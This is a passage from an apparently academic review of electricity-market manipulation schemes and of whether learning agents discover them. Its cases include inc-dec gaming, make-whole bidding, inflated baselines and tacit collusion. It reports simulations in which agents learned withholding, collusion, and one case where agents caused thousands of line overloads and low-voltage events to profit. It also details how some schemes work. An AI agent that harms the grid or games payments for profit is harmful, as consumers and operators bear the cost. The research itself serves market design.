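This case is the closest to reinforcement learning. The operators sent JPMorgan daily reports of which offers they had accepted and at what price, and the traders used them to predict how the software would respond. An agent would need to control offers in both markets, set different prices for different parts of a plant's output and receive the make-whole payment as part of its reward. It would not need partners or private information. An agent trained in a simulator that leaves out make-whole payments could not find the scheme.

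### Trades made to collect a rebate

A trader can also profit from a payment that depends on how much it trades. Operators typically collect more from the charge for transmission losses than the losses cost, and they refund the surplus. If the refund depends on the volume of trades, a trader can schedule 1,000 MWh from node 1 to node 2 and another 1,000 MWh from node 2 to node 1. The two positions cancel whatever happens to prices. With a refund of $0.80 per MWh and transmission fees of $0.50 per MWh, the trader makes $600 an hour.

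In the best-known power case, FERC accused Powhatan Energy Fund of placing offsetting trades in 2010 to collect such refunds in PJM, the market that covers much of the Mid-Atlantic. Powhatan fought the accusation in public and in court, arguing that no rule forbade the trades and that the market's design made them profitable.

Much smaller prizes have had a similar effect. FERC's staff searched Enron's online trading platform for wash trades, in which two parties buy and sell the same thing at the same price, leaving both positions unchanged. They found 386 wash trades in power over 23 months, 106 of them in October 2000, when Enron was running a promotion that awarded a big-screen television to the customer who traded the most.

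A rebate is easy for an agent to learn to exploit because the payment depends directly on trading volume and barely on prices. The agent only needs to be able to hold both positions at once and to have the refund included in its reward. If refunds arrive weeks later as a lump sum, it will have trouble linking them to particular trades.

### Inflated baselines

Customers who sell a reduction in their demand have a reason to exaggerate their baseline, the amount they would otherwise have used. Suppose a factory uses 10 MWh an hour, generating 6 itself and buying 4 from the grid. During the period that sets its baseline, it turns its generator off and buys all 10, so its meter shows 10 instead of the usual 4. If grid power costs $50 per MWh and its own costs $30, this costs an extra $120 an hour, or $4,800 over 40 hours.

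The factory then turns the generator back on. The factory's meter drops from 10 to 4 MWh an hour, and the operator pays for a reduction of 6 MWh an hour, even though the factory has used 10 MWh an hour the whole time. At $50 per MWh, the factory receives $300 an hour and recovers what it spent in 16 hours. If the formula skips days on which the factory received such payments, the false baseline can last indefinitely.

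FERC brought cases of this kind over a New England demand-reduction program against two Maine paper mills, Rumford and Lincoln, and against the energy consultant Richard Silkman and his firm. Rumford settled in March 2013. Lincoln and Silkman contested the charges, arguing that the program's rules did not prohibit what they did. FERC later cited the Rumford case in its JPMorgan order among enforcement actions that, at least in part, did not depend on the violation of a specific market rule.

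A single site can carry out the scheme without a large position. The trader must accept a loss in every hour of the baseline period before the payments start. An agent that considers only the current hour would never accept those losses. Software that controls a factory's generator or a building's battery could accept them if its training covers several weeks at a time and its reward includes the payments.

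### The requirements side by side

The delay in this table is the time between the act that sets up the scheme and the event that makes it profitable. Final settlement can take longer.

| Scheme | Markets or payments involved | Delay before the profit | Can one trader do it? | False statement needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | One energy market | None | Yes, if its capacity moves the price | No |
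| Inc-dec gaming | Day-ahead and redispatch | Hours to a day | Yes | No |
| Load Shift | Schedules and transmission rights | Hours, once it holds the rights | Yes, if others don't set the congestion price | Yes, about where customers are |
| Death Star | Congestion payments and outside lines | Hours | Only with access to outside lines | Yes, schedules with no power behind them |
| Ricochet | Day-ahead and real-time | About a day | Usually needs a partner outside the state | No, but it disguises where the power came from |
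| Fat Boy | Day-ahead schedules and real-time | About a day | Yes, with power to deliver | Yes, about consumption |
| Get Shorty | Day-ahead and hour-ahead reserves | Hours to a day | Yes | Yes, if it has no plant on standby |
| Virtual bids to raise transmission rights | Day-ahead, real-time and transmission rights | None on the rights; the loss comes a day later | Yes | No |
| Trades to move an index | Physical power and a linked contract | Days to months | Yes, if the market is thin | No, unless the trades are shams |
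| Make-whole bidding | Day-ahead, real-time and make-whole payments | About a day | Yes | Usually not |
| Rebate trades | Energy trades and a refund | Until the refund | Yes | No |
| Inflated baseline | Grid purchases and payments for reduced demand | Days to weeks | Yes | No explicit one, but the meter reading misleads |

Several of the best-known schemes involved false claims about plants, customers or flows. A bidding agent that can only choose prices and quantities cannot make most of those claims. It can still use inc-dec gaming, make-whole bidding and virtual bids in support of transmission rights, because these require only ordinary offers.

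The record provides little evidence of how easy these schemes were to discover, because it contains only schemes that were caught. It omits traders who tried ideas that failed and traders whose schemes still work. Many cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the regulator's version of events, and the size of a penalty is a poor guide to the profit. Most of the cases here are American, which may partly reflect where investigators had the data and the legal power to look. Comparing an agent's strategies with this table would miss any scheme that no regulator has described.

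An agent can also fail to find a listed scheme because the scheme is no longer profitable. FERC's staff concluded that manipulation in California would not have succeeded without underlying market dysfunction, and operators have since changed many of the rules involved. A fair test has to use the rules in force when the original traders profited from the scheme.

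## Theory: which schemes a profit maximizer should find

A profit-maximizing agent has a reason to adopt a scheme only if the scheme is profitable given what everyone else is doing. Economists call the most profitable reply to other people's behavior a best response. A single agent can reach a scheme that is its best response by increasing its own profit, but if the scheme depends on rivals holding back, several agents have to reach it together.

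Most recorded schemes are one trader's best response. Make-whole bidding and inflated baselines exploit a payment formula, so they work without rivals' cooperation. Rivals can still spoil such a scheme by copying it. If an operator shares a fixed surplus among traders by volume, a refund of $0.80 per MWh no longer exceeds a $0.50 fee once total volume has grown by 60 percent. Tacit collusion is different because each seller gives up sales it could win today. Withholding can be one seller's best response or part of a collusive arrangement.

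### Withholding as an optimization problem

In the withholding example above, a seller with 1,000 MWh and a cost of $40 raised the price from $50 to $80 by holding back 200 MWh. That is $0.15 for each megawatt-hour withheld. If the price keeps rising at that rate, a seller that withholds w megawatt-hours earns

(1,000 − w) × (10 + 0.15w).

This profit peaks when w is about 467. At that point the price is $120 and the profit is about $42,700, compared with $10,000 if the seller withholds nothing. The gap between price and cost at the peak equals $0.15 times the output the seller has not already sold at a fixed price. If it has sold 900 MWh in advance, the best amount to withhold drops to 17 MWh. This result fits FERC's explanation of Duke's restraint in 2000.

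Optimization models do the same calculation but replace the assumed $0.15 with a full model of the market. The bidder must also allow for what it doesn't know about its rivals. *Strategic bidding of transmission-constrained GENCOs with incomplete information* (2005) handles this by giving each rival generating company a set of possible types. It then looks for an equilibrium in which every company chooses a whole curve of prices and quantities.

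Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues (2024) write in *Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation* that conventional optimization methods can find the exact optimum but have difficulty with sequences of bids and with plants that must be either on or off. JPMorgan's make-whole bids relied on both. A conventional optimizer should therefore find withholding easily but may miss make-whole bidding, even when the rules include the payment.

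### Why competition does not eliminate inc-dec gaming

Hirth and Schlecht argue that competition between plants would not eliminate the profit from inc-dec gaming, because the profit comes from combining a zonal market with a locational one and doesn't require market power. Holmberg and Lazarczyk (2015), in *Comparison of Congestion Management Techniques*, had already found that, with many producers and no uncertainty, zonal pricing leads to the same efficient dispatch as nodal pricing but with extra payments. Holmberg later set out the reasoning step by step in a model.

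Suppose many small plants share each node of the earlier inc-dec example (demand of 100 MWh at node 1 and 800 at node 2, a 500 MWh line, and 700 MWh of capacity at node 1). Some plants at node 1 are cheaper than others, and the 600th megawatt-hour there costs $20. At node 2, the 300th costs $40. The argument works backwards from the last stage:

1. In redispatch, no plant can move the price, so each offers at cost. Whatever happened the day before, node 1 ends up producing 600 MWh and node 2 produces 300. The redispatch price is therefore $20 at node 1 and $40 at node 2.
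2. In the day-ahead auction, a plant at node 2 will not sell for less than $40, because it can wait and receive $40 in redispatch.
3. A plant at node 1 with a cost above $20 can sell day-ahead and buy the power back at $20. It gains at any price above $20, so it offers at $20 even if its fuel costs $60. The cheaper plants offer at their own cost.
4. The auction needs 900 MWh. It takes all 700 from node 1 and the remaining 200 from node 2, and the offers from node 2 set the price at $40.

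The line can't carry 100 MWh of what node 1 has sold, so the most expensive plants there buy it back at $20. They make $2,000 without producing anything. Every plant at node 1 earns $20 more per megawatt-hour of capacity than it would under locational prices. Lower offers from node 1 wouldn't change this, because plants at node 2 set the price.

More capacity at node 1 would eliminate the gap for the plants there. With 1,000 MWh, the auction could meet all its demand from node 1, and the price would fall to $20. The plants at node 2 would then sell nothing day-ahead and provide 300 MWh in redispatch at $40. Holmberg calls this the "off-and-then-on-again" game and finds it less harmful in theory, since producers earn what locational prices would have paid them. In practice, the operator has to buy more power shortly before delivery, when fewer plants can respond.

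*Strategisches Dilemma in lokalen Redispatch Märkten* (Zobernig, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where sellers behind the constraint have so much capacity that offering all of it would eliminate their profit. Each wants to sell as much as it can, but together they must offer less than total demand. In the example, owners with 1,000 MWh would have to withhold more than 100 MWh from the auction, and each would prefer that another owner do it. Inc-dec gaming then does depend on coordination. Zobernig and colleagues conclude that this problem and uncertainty make such gaming much less important for long-term investment. However, their learning agents coordinated well, offering more than 90 percent of the best joint quantity.

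The derivation assumes that plants are flexible, demand is fixed, and everyone knows both demand and costs. *Congestion Management Games in Electricity Markets* (Ehrhart, Eicke and colleagues, including Hirth and Schlecht, 2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. Its model has a limited number of sellers who don't know each other's costs and can't be sure the line will be congested. Inc-dec gaming is still rational in this model, and none of the paper's seven variations eliminates it entirely.

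The scheme also requires a market to set the redispatch payment. Under cost-based redispatch, a plant that the operator orders to reduce output pays back the fuel cost it saves. A plant with a fuel cost of $60 per MWh that sold at $40 would have to pay back $60, so it would lose $20 per MWh. Holmberg cites an estimate by Hirth and others that redispatch volumes in Germany would grow by 300 to 700 percent if the country replaced its cost-based system with a market.

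Evidence from real markets suggests that inc-dec gaming is a smaller problem than market power. Palovic, Brandstätt and colleagues, in *Strategisches Verhalten bei marktbasiertem Redispatch*, reviewed international experience and found that in most accounts the problem is weak competition inside congested areas, and inc-dec gaming is a side effect. The British regulator Ofgem estimated that gaming through market power raised redispatch costs at the border between Scotland and England by £106 to £115 million, and inc-dec gaming raised them by £19 to £36 million. So a small bidder can profit from inc-dec gaming, but a large one behind the same line can usually make far more.

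Holmberg also shows that the logic applies to other physical limits that the day-ahead market ignores, such as those on voltage or on how fast plants can change output. A learning agent could therefore find a form of inc-dec gaming very different from Enron's.

### High prices in repeated auctions

In the earlier example of two $40 plants that both offer at $80, each is tempted to undercut the other. *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (Fabra, 2003) shows that collusion is easier in uniform auctions, where every seller receives the same price, than in discriminatory auctions, where each receives its own offer. The harshest punishment that sellers can credibly threaten is the same in both, but in a uniform auction a seller can submit low offers that don't affect what it is paid but that leave its rival little to gain by undercutting.

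Suppose the same two plants, A and B, offer 150 MWh and 149 MWh respectively at $0, and both offer the rest of their capacity at $80. Demand is 300 MWh, so the last megawatt-hour sets the price at $80 for everyone, and each plant still earns about $6,000. If A cuts its upper offer to $79, it sells 151 MWh but earns only $5,889, because the price falls and B's low offers protect nearly all of B's sales. If prices move in whole dollars and quantities in whole megawatt-hours, neither plant can gain by changing its offer. In a discriminatory auction, the plants couldn't protect their sales this way because the power offered at $0 would earn nothing.

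Dechenaux and Kovenock (2007), in *Tacit collusion and capacity withholding in repeated uniform price auctions*, also find that collusion is easier in uniform price auctions and that it may require sellers to withhold capacity. They find that even if sellers can submit offers with many steps, they need only one or two steps for maximal collusion, depending on how the rules define the price, so restricting software to simple offers would not prevent collusion.

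### From profitable to learnable

A reinforcement learner has to try a profitable action by chance before it can learn to repeat it. Withholding is easy to discover because, in the formula above, profit rises with each megawatt-hour withheld until the peak, so the learner can improve through small steps. Make-whole bidding is harder to discover because an inflated price for the minimum block gets the plant rejected unless the seller also offers the rest of its output cheaply.

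Suppose a scheme requires setting three prices, with ten options for each, and only one of the 1,000 combinations is profitable. An agent that tries a random combination one day in twenty will find the profitable one every 20,000 days on average, or about every 55 years. It will take less time if neighboring combinations are also profitable. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues train their agents on 100,000 market clearings, enough to find the combination about five times. That many clearings would take about a year in five-minute auctions but 274 years in daily ones, so a firm would have to train such an agent mostly in a simulator.

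Training agents in simulation can be slow. Wolgast and Nieße (2023), in *Approximating Energy Market Clearing and Bidding With Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that agents can need millions of interactions, each of which may require a full calculation of flows on the grid. They replaced that calculation with a neural network trained to approximate it. The agents then trained in about a tenth of the time but performed slightly worse.

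An agent may try a profitable scheme and fail to recognize it because the results vary by chance. The old plant in the inc-dec example gained $750 when the line was congested and lost $1,000 when it wasn't. If congestion occurs 70 percent of the time, the average gain is $225, and the agent needs about 50 attempts before that average is two standard errors above zero. At 60 percent, the average gain is only $50 and the agent needs almost 1,200 attempts, so an agent that bids once a day would need more than three years to be reasonably sure the scheme is profitable. A good congestion forecast among the agent's inputs would shorten that time considerably.

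Delay can also keep an agent from adopting a profitable scheme. The factory with the inflated baseline lost $120 an hour for 40 hours and then gained $300 an hour. Even if the payments start at once and never end, an agent that discounts each hour's profit by a factor γ will find the scheme worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.97. At 0.95, the agent would be right to reject it, given how it values future profit. With a higher γ, it still has to work out which earlier actions earned the payments, a difficulty known as credit assignment. Basic Q-learning passes a reward back one step per update, so it takes many repetitions before the first payment affects the value the agent assigns to its actions in the first hour of the baseline period.

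Designers can remove some of this difficulty without thinking about manipulation. If one decision covers both the day-ahead and redispatch offers, and the agent receives its total profit after settlement, inc-dec gaming becomes a one-step problem. Wolgast and Nieße point out that the long-run value of an action in such a problem equals its reward.

Credit assignment gets harder when rivals are learning too. An independent Q-learner treats other sellers as part of its surroundings, so it can't tell a rival's new offer from a change in demand. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues prove that payoff estimates converge to their true values in a simple market if each agent's estimate takes everyone's actions into account and the agents keep trying every relevant combination. A simulator can supply all those actions during training, but a real firm rarely sees its rivals' offers in time. The proof also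 doesn't show that the agents will reach a Nash equilibrium, and Wolgast and Nieße describe guaranteeing this as an unsolved problem.

High prices between learning agents may therefore mean either that the agents expect retaliation if they undercut or that they have failed to learn that undercutting pays. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues propose measuring the "optimality deficit", the extra profit an agent could make by switching to its best offer while its rivals' offers stay the same. If two plants with costs of $40 both offer everything at $80, each earns $6,000 but could earn $11,700 by offering at $79, a deficit of $5,700. Either explanation could produce this deficit, but an experimenter can tell them apart by forcing one plant to undercut and watching how the other responds.

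### Learners that cannot collude

Some learners provably avoid collusion, at least in one standard model of price competition. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) study two sellers with the same costs who repeatedly choose prices. Buyers shift gradually towards the cheaper seller instead of all switching at once. In earlier simulations of this market by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learners reached collusive prices.

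The result concerns agents that stop using actions with a consistently bad record. Let r_s(a) be the profit that action a would have earned in round s, given what the rival did. After t rounds, action a is "δ-dominated" if there is another action a′ for which

number of rounds with r_s(a) ≥ r_s(a′) ≤ δt.

With δ at 0.01, for example, a price of $80 is dominated if some other price would have earned more in at least 99 percent of past rounds. An agent is domination-avoiding if, for a small enough δ, it almost never plays dominated actions in the long run.

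When two such agents meet, they eliminate prices one after another. If the highest available price does worse than a lower one whatever the rival charges, both agents eventually drop it. Once that price is gone, the same may become true of the next highest, and so on down. Low prices are eliminated in the same way, starting from the lowest. Nisan and Zerah prove that if adjacent prices are at most ε apart, both agents end up within 2ε of the competitive duopoly price in almost every round.

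That price can still be well above cost. If buyers have no alternative to the two sellers, the price equals c + 2/μ, where c is the cost and μ measures how strongly buyers react to price. With a cost of $40 and μ at 0.1 per dollar, the sellers settle at $60. This price is supra-competitive in the sense used here, even though the sellers aren't colluding.

Many common algorithms are domination-avoiding, including several that favor actions with a good average record. An agent is also domination-avoiding if it minimizes internal regret, meaning that it couldn't have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one action with another. Minimizing external regret, which means doing about as well over time as the best single action would have done, isn't enough. Nisan and Zerah construct agents that minimize external regret and still reach arbitrarily high prices.

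Q-learners can collude because they value future profit, so they can accept a lower profit now to avoid a price war later. A domination-avoiding agent can't do this even with memory, because it remains domination-avoiding if it runs a separate copy of its algorithm for each recent pair of prices. High prices can persist even when γ is 0 and Q-learners ignore future profit, because a Q-learner updates its estimate for an offer only when it uses that offer. It may therefore keep undervaluing a lower price that it rarely tries.

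An agent that could not wait for later rewards would be at a serious disadvantage in a power market. A battery loses money when it charges and earns it back later, so an agent that avoided every immediate loss would never charge it. Its designer could treat a whole day's schedule as one action, so that the agent could trade normally within the day but could not sustain collusion that depends on rewards on later days. The agent could still inflate a baseline if the cost and the payments fell within the same day.

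The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to electricity auctions. For games in general, Nisan and Zerah prove only that domination-avoiding agents abandon actions that repeated elimination removes. In the example with the $0 offers, neither plant can gain by changing its offer, so elimination never removes these offers, and the theorem can't rule out a price of $80. It doesn't rule out withholding by a pivotal supplier either, because a high offer is that supplier's best response. And it requires every seller to use a domination-avoiding agent, which no single firm can ensure.

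### A predicted order

These considerations suggest a ranking of the schemes from easiest to hardest for reinforcement learners that start from scratch. The ranking assumes that the agent can take the necessary actions and that its reward includes all the relevant payments. The last column gives a change that should make the agent abandon the scheme.

| Order | Scheme | What the learner faces | Change that should end it |
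|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Withholding by a pivotal supplier | Immediate reward; small steps help | Advance sales of nearly all its output |
| 2 | Rebate trades with a prompt refund | Nearly certain reward; must hold offsetting trades | A refund below the trading fee |
| 3 | Inc-dec gaming | Two linked offers; profit depends on congestion | Cost-based redispatch |
| 4 | Virtual bids to raise transmission rights | Small bids may have no effect | Transmission rights left out of the reward |
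| 5 | Make-whole bidding | Several prices must be right at once | Payments based on actual cost |
| 6 | Tacit collusion | Rivals must learn restraint too | No weight on future profit |
| 7 | Inflated baseline | A long run of losses first | A short planning horizon |
| 8 | Trades to move an index | Long delay and a noisy effect on price | The linked contract left out of the reward |

Virtual bids rank below inc-dec gaming because they work only above a certain size. In the earlier example, a bid of less than 20 MWh left spare capacity on the line and had no effect, so an agent that experimented with small bids would get no signal that larger ones could be profitable. The table leaves out schemes that need false reports or outside partners.

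Tacit collusion's place in the ranking is the least certain. It should be hard to learn where undercutting is very profitable, and much easier in a uniform auction where sellers have protected most of their output with low offers. There, collusion could survive even if the agents put no weight on future profit. Rebate trades would fall several places in the ranking if the refund arrived weeks later.

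Language models may find schemes in a different order. A model that has read the make-whole formula could work out the right combination of prices without trying the other 999. It may also recall famous schemes such as inc-dec gaming more readily than obscure ones that are easier to learn.

### What theory cannot settle

Equilibrium analysis identifies outcomes that no seller would want to leave, but it doesn't explain how sellers get there. The two plants at $80 could also have settled at $60 or $100 with the same kind of offers. The price a pair of learners reaches may depend on their starting estimates and on chance.

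The results also give little indication of how long learning would take. Nisan and Zerah's theorem describes what happens after sufficiently many rounds, and the market's rules may change before then. The sellers in Holmberg's model know the redispatch prices from the start, but a real agent would have to learn them as other bidders adapted and the grid changed.

The biggest unknown is which profits trading firms include in their software's reward, and so which of these schemes it could learn at all.

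## Simulations: learning agents and the rules of the market

In a simulation, the researcher decides which profits count, which offers an agent can make and which payments the market includes. The researcher can therefore test directly whether an agent finds the schemes that are profitable in theory. But the researcher can also unintentionally make a scheme easy to find by leaving the agent little else to do.

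### Learning to mark up

In *Evaluation of Market Rules Using a Multi-Agent System Method*, Yu, Liu and Price (2010) tested whether learning generators would exploit California's market and whether mitigation would stop them. Price worked for CAISO. Their model of the western US grid has 225 buses, the points where lines, plants and customers connect. Twenty-three thermal generators in California learned to bid, while hydroelectric and other renewable plants followed their historical output. The simulation covered 184 days, using demand from May to October 2004.

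Each generator used Q-learning and took one step a day. It observed the forecast demand in its zone and the price on the last day with similar demand. It then chose a markup of zero to 16 percent on its energy cost and another markup on its price for reserves. Its reward was the day's profit.

Yu and colleagues ran three versions of the market 15 times each. In the first, every generator offered at cost. In the second, the generators learned freely, and customers' total payments rose by an average of 9.7 percent. The largest generator's profit rose by 47.9 percent. The third version added mitigation, in which the operator cleared the market twice, first with only the line limits it considered competitive and then with all of them. If a generator had to produce more in the second calculation, the operator cut its offer to no more than 10 percent above cost. With this mitigation, payments rose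 by only 2 percent, and the largest generator gained nothing from strategic bidding.

Two generators owned 64 percent of the capacity in one area. On a high-demand day in one run, they favored markups of 12 and 8 percent without mitigation, and 8 and 4 percent with it. Neither favored the maximum of 16 percent, because two smaller rivals would have taken some of their sales. Yu and colleagues call this implicit collusion, but each generator may have found its markup profitable whatever the other did.

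In a further test, Yu and colleagues gave some of the plants to utilities whose customers needed twice as much power at peak as those plants could produce. A utility with 1,000 MWh to sell and 2,000 MWh to buy loses $1,000 for every $1/MWh increase in the price. One large generator that had learned high markups on high-demand days learned low ones when such a utility owned it. The algorithm was the same, so the owner's different incentive explains the lower markups.

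These generators learned to withhold within half a year of simulated trading, which fits the expectation that withholding is the easiest scheme to find. But the only energy decision they could make was the size of a markup. They could not sell in a second market, place virtual bids or take capacity out of service. They also could not ask for many times their cost, as some generators did in the summer of 2000.

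### How large does a seller have to be?

Ten years later, *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) let a learner choose from a wider range of prices. The paper modeled the UK market of 2018, with 60 companies, 1,085 power plants and no limits on transmission lines. One company, or several acting as a single bidder, learned what to offer while all the others offered at cost. The twelve bidders tested ranged from Ørsted, with 2,739 MW, to a group of six companies with 46,929 MW, roughly half of the country's capacity.

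The learner used an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which one neural network chooses a bid and a second estimates the reward it will bring. The first network then shifts its bids in the direction that the second predicts will bring a higher reward. The learner could bid any price up to a cap of £600 per MWh.

The average price stayed between £70 and £100 when the learner was small and jumped to between £170 and £220 when it was large. Kell and colleagues report that prices begin to rise when the bidder owns about 11 percent of capacity and climb steeply above about 35 percent. The second figure is approximate, because they place the jump at 25,000 MW in some passages and 30,000 MW in others. They tested no bidder between 23,427 MW and 31,818 MW, so the jump could be anywhere in that range.

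When Kell and colleagues lowered the cap to £150, roughly double the average price in 2018, the learner's size stopped mattering and prices stayed between about £60 and £80. In a separate test with the largest group, prices rose sharply once the cap exceeded about £190.

The reward in this study was the average market price, with no term for the agent's costs or sales. Kell and colleagues argue that this closely matches profit because a rejected bid earns nothing, but at a given market price their formula gives the agent the same reward whether or not it sells. The agent therefore loses nothing by bidding too high to sell, which may explain why Ørsted, though tiny, asked for the full £600 even more often than the group of six did. The thresholds show how large a seller must be to move the price, but not how large it must be to profit from doing so, which is also part of market power.

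The largest group mostly offered its plants at £600 or zero. This resembles the "hockey stick" offers of 2000. But the companies in the group did not have to learn to cooperate, because Kell and colleagues had merged them into one bidder.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Yu and colleagues warned that Q-learning's tables become unmanageable when agents have many choices, and later studies mostly use neural networks. Researchers have also begun to simulate markets that adapt. *A Reinforcement Learning-based Transmission Expansion Framework Considering Strategic Bidding in Electricity Markets* jointly trains generators' bids and decisions about new transmission lines on a 30-bus grid. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues propose making the market designer an agent too, to look for rules that withstand strategic sellers.

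### Why a learner can miss inc-dec gaming

Inc-dec gaming needs two markets, so an agent must learn more than how large a markup to charge. *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (van der Holst, Swarts and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other research teams trained several learning agents in local markets for relieving congestion. The agents did not know one another's costs or the details of the grid, yet they arrived at inc-dec gaming as their best strategy.

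A standard learning algorithm doesn't always find inc-dec gaming. In *Model design for the analysis of market-based redispatch*, Zobernig, Tolstrup and colleagues used DDPG to train agents representing gas and wind plants in a day-ahead market followed by redispatch. Some of the agents earned less than they would have by offering everything at cost, because an agent moving towards inc-dec gaming loses money until its bids are large enough to affect congestion.

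The old plant from the earlier example shows this. It costs $60 per MWh to run, and its owner can sell day-ahead at $40 and buy back in redispatch at $25. Suppose the plant can now produce 100 MWh, but the line still has room for 30. The owner has to deliver the first 30 MWh it sells and loses $20 on each. Only sales beyond that overload the line, and the owner earns $15 on each of those MWh.

| Sold day-ahead | Delivered | Bought back | Profit |
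|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MWh | 10 MWh | 0 | −$200 |
| 30 MWh | 30 MWh | 0 | −$600 |
| 70 MWh | 30 MWh | 40 MWh | 0 |
| 100 MWh | 30 MWh | 70 MWh | $450 |

An agent that sells 10 MWh will find that selling less improves its profit, and it will cut its sales to zero. Inc-dec gaming can therefore have the same drawback as virtual bids that support transmission rights, where an agent can't learn from small attempts that large ones are profitable. This problem does not arise when the line is already full.

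Zobernig and colleagues solved this problem by splitting the agent's decision in two. Instead of choosing its bids for both markets at once, the agent now chose its day-ahead price and quantity, saw the result and then chose its redispatch bid. It still maximized the total profit from both markets. They argue that this simplifies the search without adding assumptions about how the agent should bid.

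*Model Design for the Analysis of Market-Based Redispatch* (Zobernig, 2023), a talk about the same project, compared two redispatch payment rules for a monopolist agent. When redispatch paid only the agent's costs, it sold as much as possible day-ahead, at a price close to that of the most expensive accepted plant. When redispatch paid market prices, the agent held power back from the day-ahead auction, made the congestion worse and earned most of its profit from redispatch, which is the form of inc-dec gaming that suits the expensive end of a line.

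The comparison is valuable because the agent dropped the scheme when the payment behind it was gone, as theory predicts. But the agent was a monopolist, so the result is less informative about competitive markets. It can't settle whether gaming is a risk only if the seller has market power, as Zobernig says in a slide presentation, or whether small competitive sellers can profit from it too, as they do in Holmberg's model and in Hirth and Schlecht's.

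### Four markets and a staged curriculum

The most demanding test is by Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They started with a six-bus grid on which earlier researchers had calculated the equilibrium for a day-ahead and a redispatch market. Their agent used TD3, a refinement of DDPG that is less prone to overestimating the reward because it uses two networks to estimate it instead of one.

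With the two markets alone, the agent found the same strategy as the earlier calculation and earned 99.8 percent of the calculated profit. Most of the profit came from inc-dec gaming. Training took about 1,000 simulated days. However, Zobernig and colleagues had restricted the agent's choices to those in the earlier model to compare the two. The result shows that the algorithm can find a known best answer among those choices, but is weaker evidence of what it would do with more freedom.

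They then added two markets for balancing, the last-minute correction of differences between supply and demand. A plant could now bid four times for the same day:

| Market | Closes | What the plant sells |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing capacity | 10:00 the day before | A promise to stand ready |
| Day-ahead | 12:00 the day before | Energy for the next day |
| Redispatch | 18:00 the day before | More or less output, to relieve a line |
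| Balancing energy | 25 minutes before delivery | Output changes from the capacity it promised |

In the first three markets, the agent set a price and a quantity for each time period. In the last market, it set only a price, because its promised capacity determined the quantity. It observed its available capacity, the power it had already sold, the prices of the last three days and a weather forecast. The simulations used Austrian data from November 2022 to October 2023 to make demand, wind and sunshine vary realistically.

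The markets constrain one another. For example, a plant that promises to reduce its output for balancing has to offer that capacity day-ahead at the lowest allowed price. It also can't use that capacity in redispatch, so a bid at 10:00 can rule out inc-dec gaming at 18:00.

With standard training, the agent settled on a compromise between the strategies that suited each market, and it earned much less than it could have. Zobernig and colleagues blame the usual mathematical framework for reinforcement learning, which assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision. The agent's state did not include its earlier bids, although these still affected what it could earn. In principle, Q-learning can pass a reward back through any number of steps, but only if the agent can tell apart the situations that lead to different rewards.

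They solved the problem with a three-stage curriculum. The agent practiced first in the two balancing markets, then in redispatch, and finally in all of them, with the day-ahead market present throughout. An extra input showed the agent which markets were open at each stage, and they credited each bid in the training records with the profit from later markets as well as its own.

Both methods used the same amount of training, 6,720 simulated days (more than 18 years), but the agent with the curriculum earned considerably more. Its profits were higher in the redispatch stage than in the balancing stage because it had local market power and could use inc-dec gaming. In the final stage, it also learned to switch from inc-dec gaming to balancing when changes in renewable output or demand threatened the profit from redispatch.

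In the four-market result, the agent rediscovered the strategy with help from the curriculum. The second stage limited practice to the day-ahead and redispatch markets, though it did not specify what to bid. Whoever designed that stage knew these two markets should be paired, and practicing in only those two reduced the problem to one the agent had already solved.

A trading firm could easily use the same kind of curriculum without intending any manipulation, because starting with a few markets and adding the rest later is an obvious way to train a bidder. The agent was also tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 256 units in each network, so its failure without a curriculum is weak evidence about what a larger agent could learn.

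In a final variation, the operator could also use promised balancing capacity for redispatch. Zobernig and colleagues expected this to give the agent more ways to protect its gains from inc-dec gaming, but its profit fell slightly. The effects of its bids had become harder to trace, and it bid more cautiously. Complicated rules may therefore delay a learning agent in finding a loophole, but they would also make the loophole harder for the market's designers to find.

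The 2026 study by Zobernig and colleagues, described earlier, examined sellers who can spoil inc-dec gaming by offering too much. Two TD3 agents could share up to 10 MW of profitable surplus, with a margin of €30 per MWh. They came close to the best joint offer even when the limit varied randomly by up to 90 percent. However, when the variation exceeded 50 percent, their bids became more aggressive and the day-ahead price collapsed more often.

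These agents chose only quantities. The model already set each seller's offer at the expected redispatch price whenever the line was congested, which is the central trick of inc-dec gaming, so the agents learned how much to use the scheme but could not have discovered it.

### A scheme that was not on record

Learning agents can also search for weaknesses that nobody has exploited. Wolgast and Nieße describe earlier work by Wolgast's group on a market for reactive power, a component of alternating current that does no useful work but helps to keep voltage within safe limits. Reactive power doesn't travel far, so the grid operator has to buy it near where it is needed. An agent learned to create a need for reactive power by changing electricity consumption, and then profited from supplying it.

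The simulated network was rural and had 97 buses. The agent controlled nine loads and nine generators near the end of one line. It could shift the loads' consumption by about an hour and a half, but it couldn't change their average consumption or its generators' offers. It learned to switch on its loads together until the voltage fell to the lower limit. The operator's software had to keep the voltage from falling further, whatever the cost, so it bought reactive power. Distant suppliers couldn't provide it because the lines were overloaded, so the agent's own generators became pivotal suppliers.

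The researchers trained 15 agents separately. All of them found the scheme, and their profits rose by an average of 323 percent. Over twelve weeks of test data, line overloads rose from three to more than 2,200 on average, and cases of low voltage rose from zero to about 3,100. No one instructed the agents to harm the grid, and damage earned them a reward only through the generators' income.

This strategy follows the logic of inc-dec gaming, in which a seller makes a problem worse and then gets paid to fix it. But it isn't a rediscovery, because no documented case matches it. The experiment therefore suggests that a list of known schemes isn't enough to judge what a learner might find.

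However, the setup made the discovery easier. The researchers picked a market they expected to be vulnerable and tripled every load in the network so that the limits would matter. The generators' offers were fixed, so the agent could raise its income only by making the operator buy more. Even then, a second learning algorithm found nothing, which shows that one failed search doesn't prove a market is safe.

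### Bidding below cost to reach a better market

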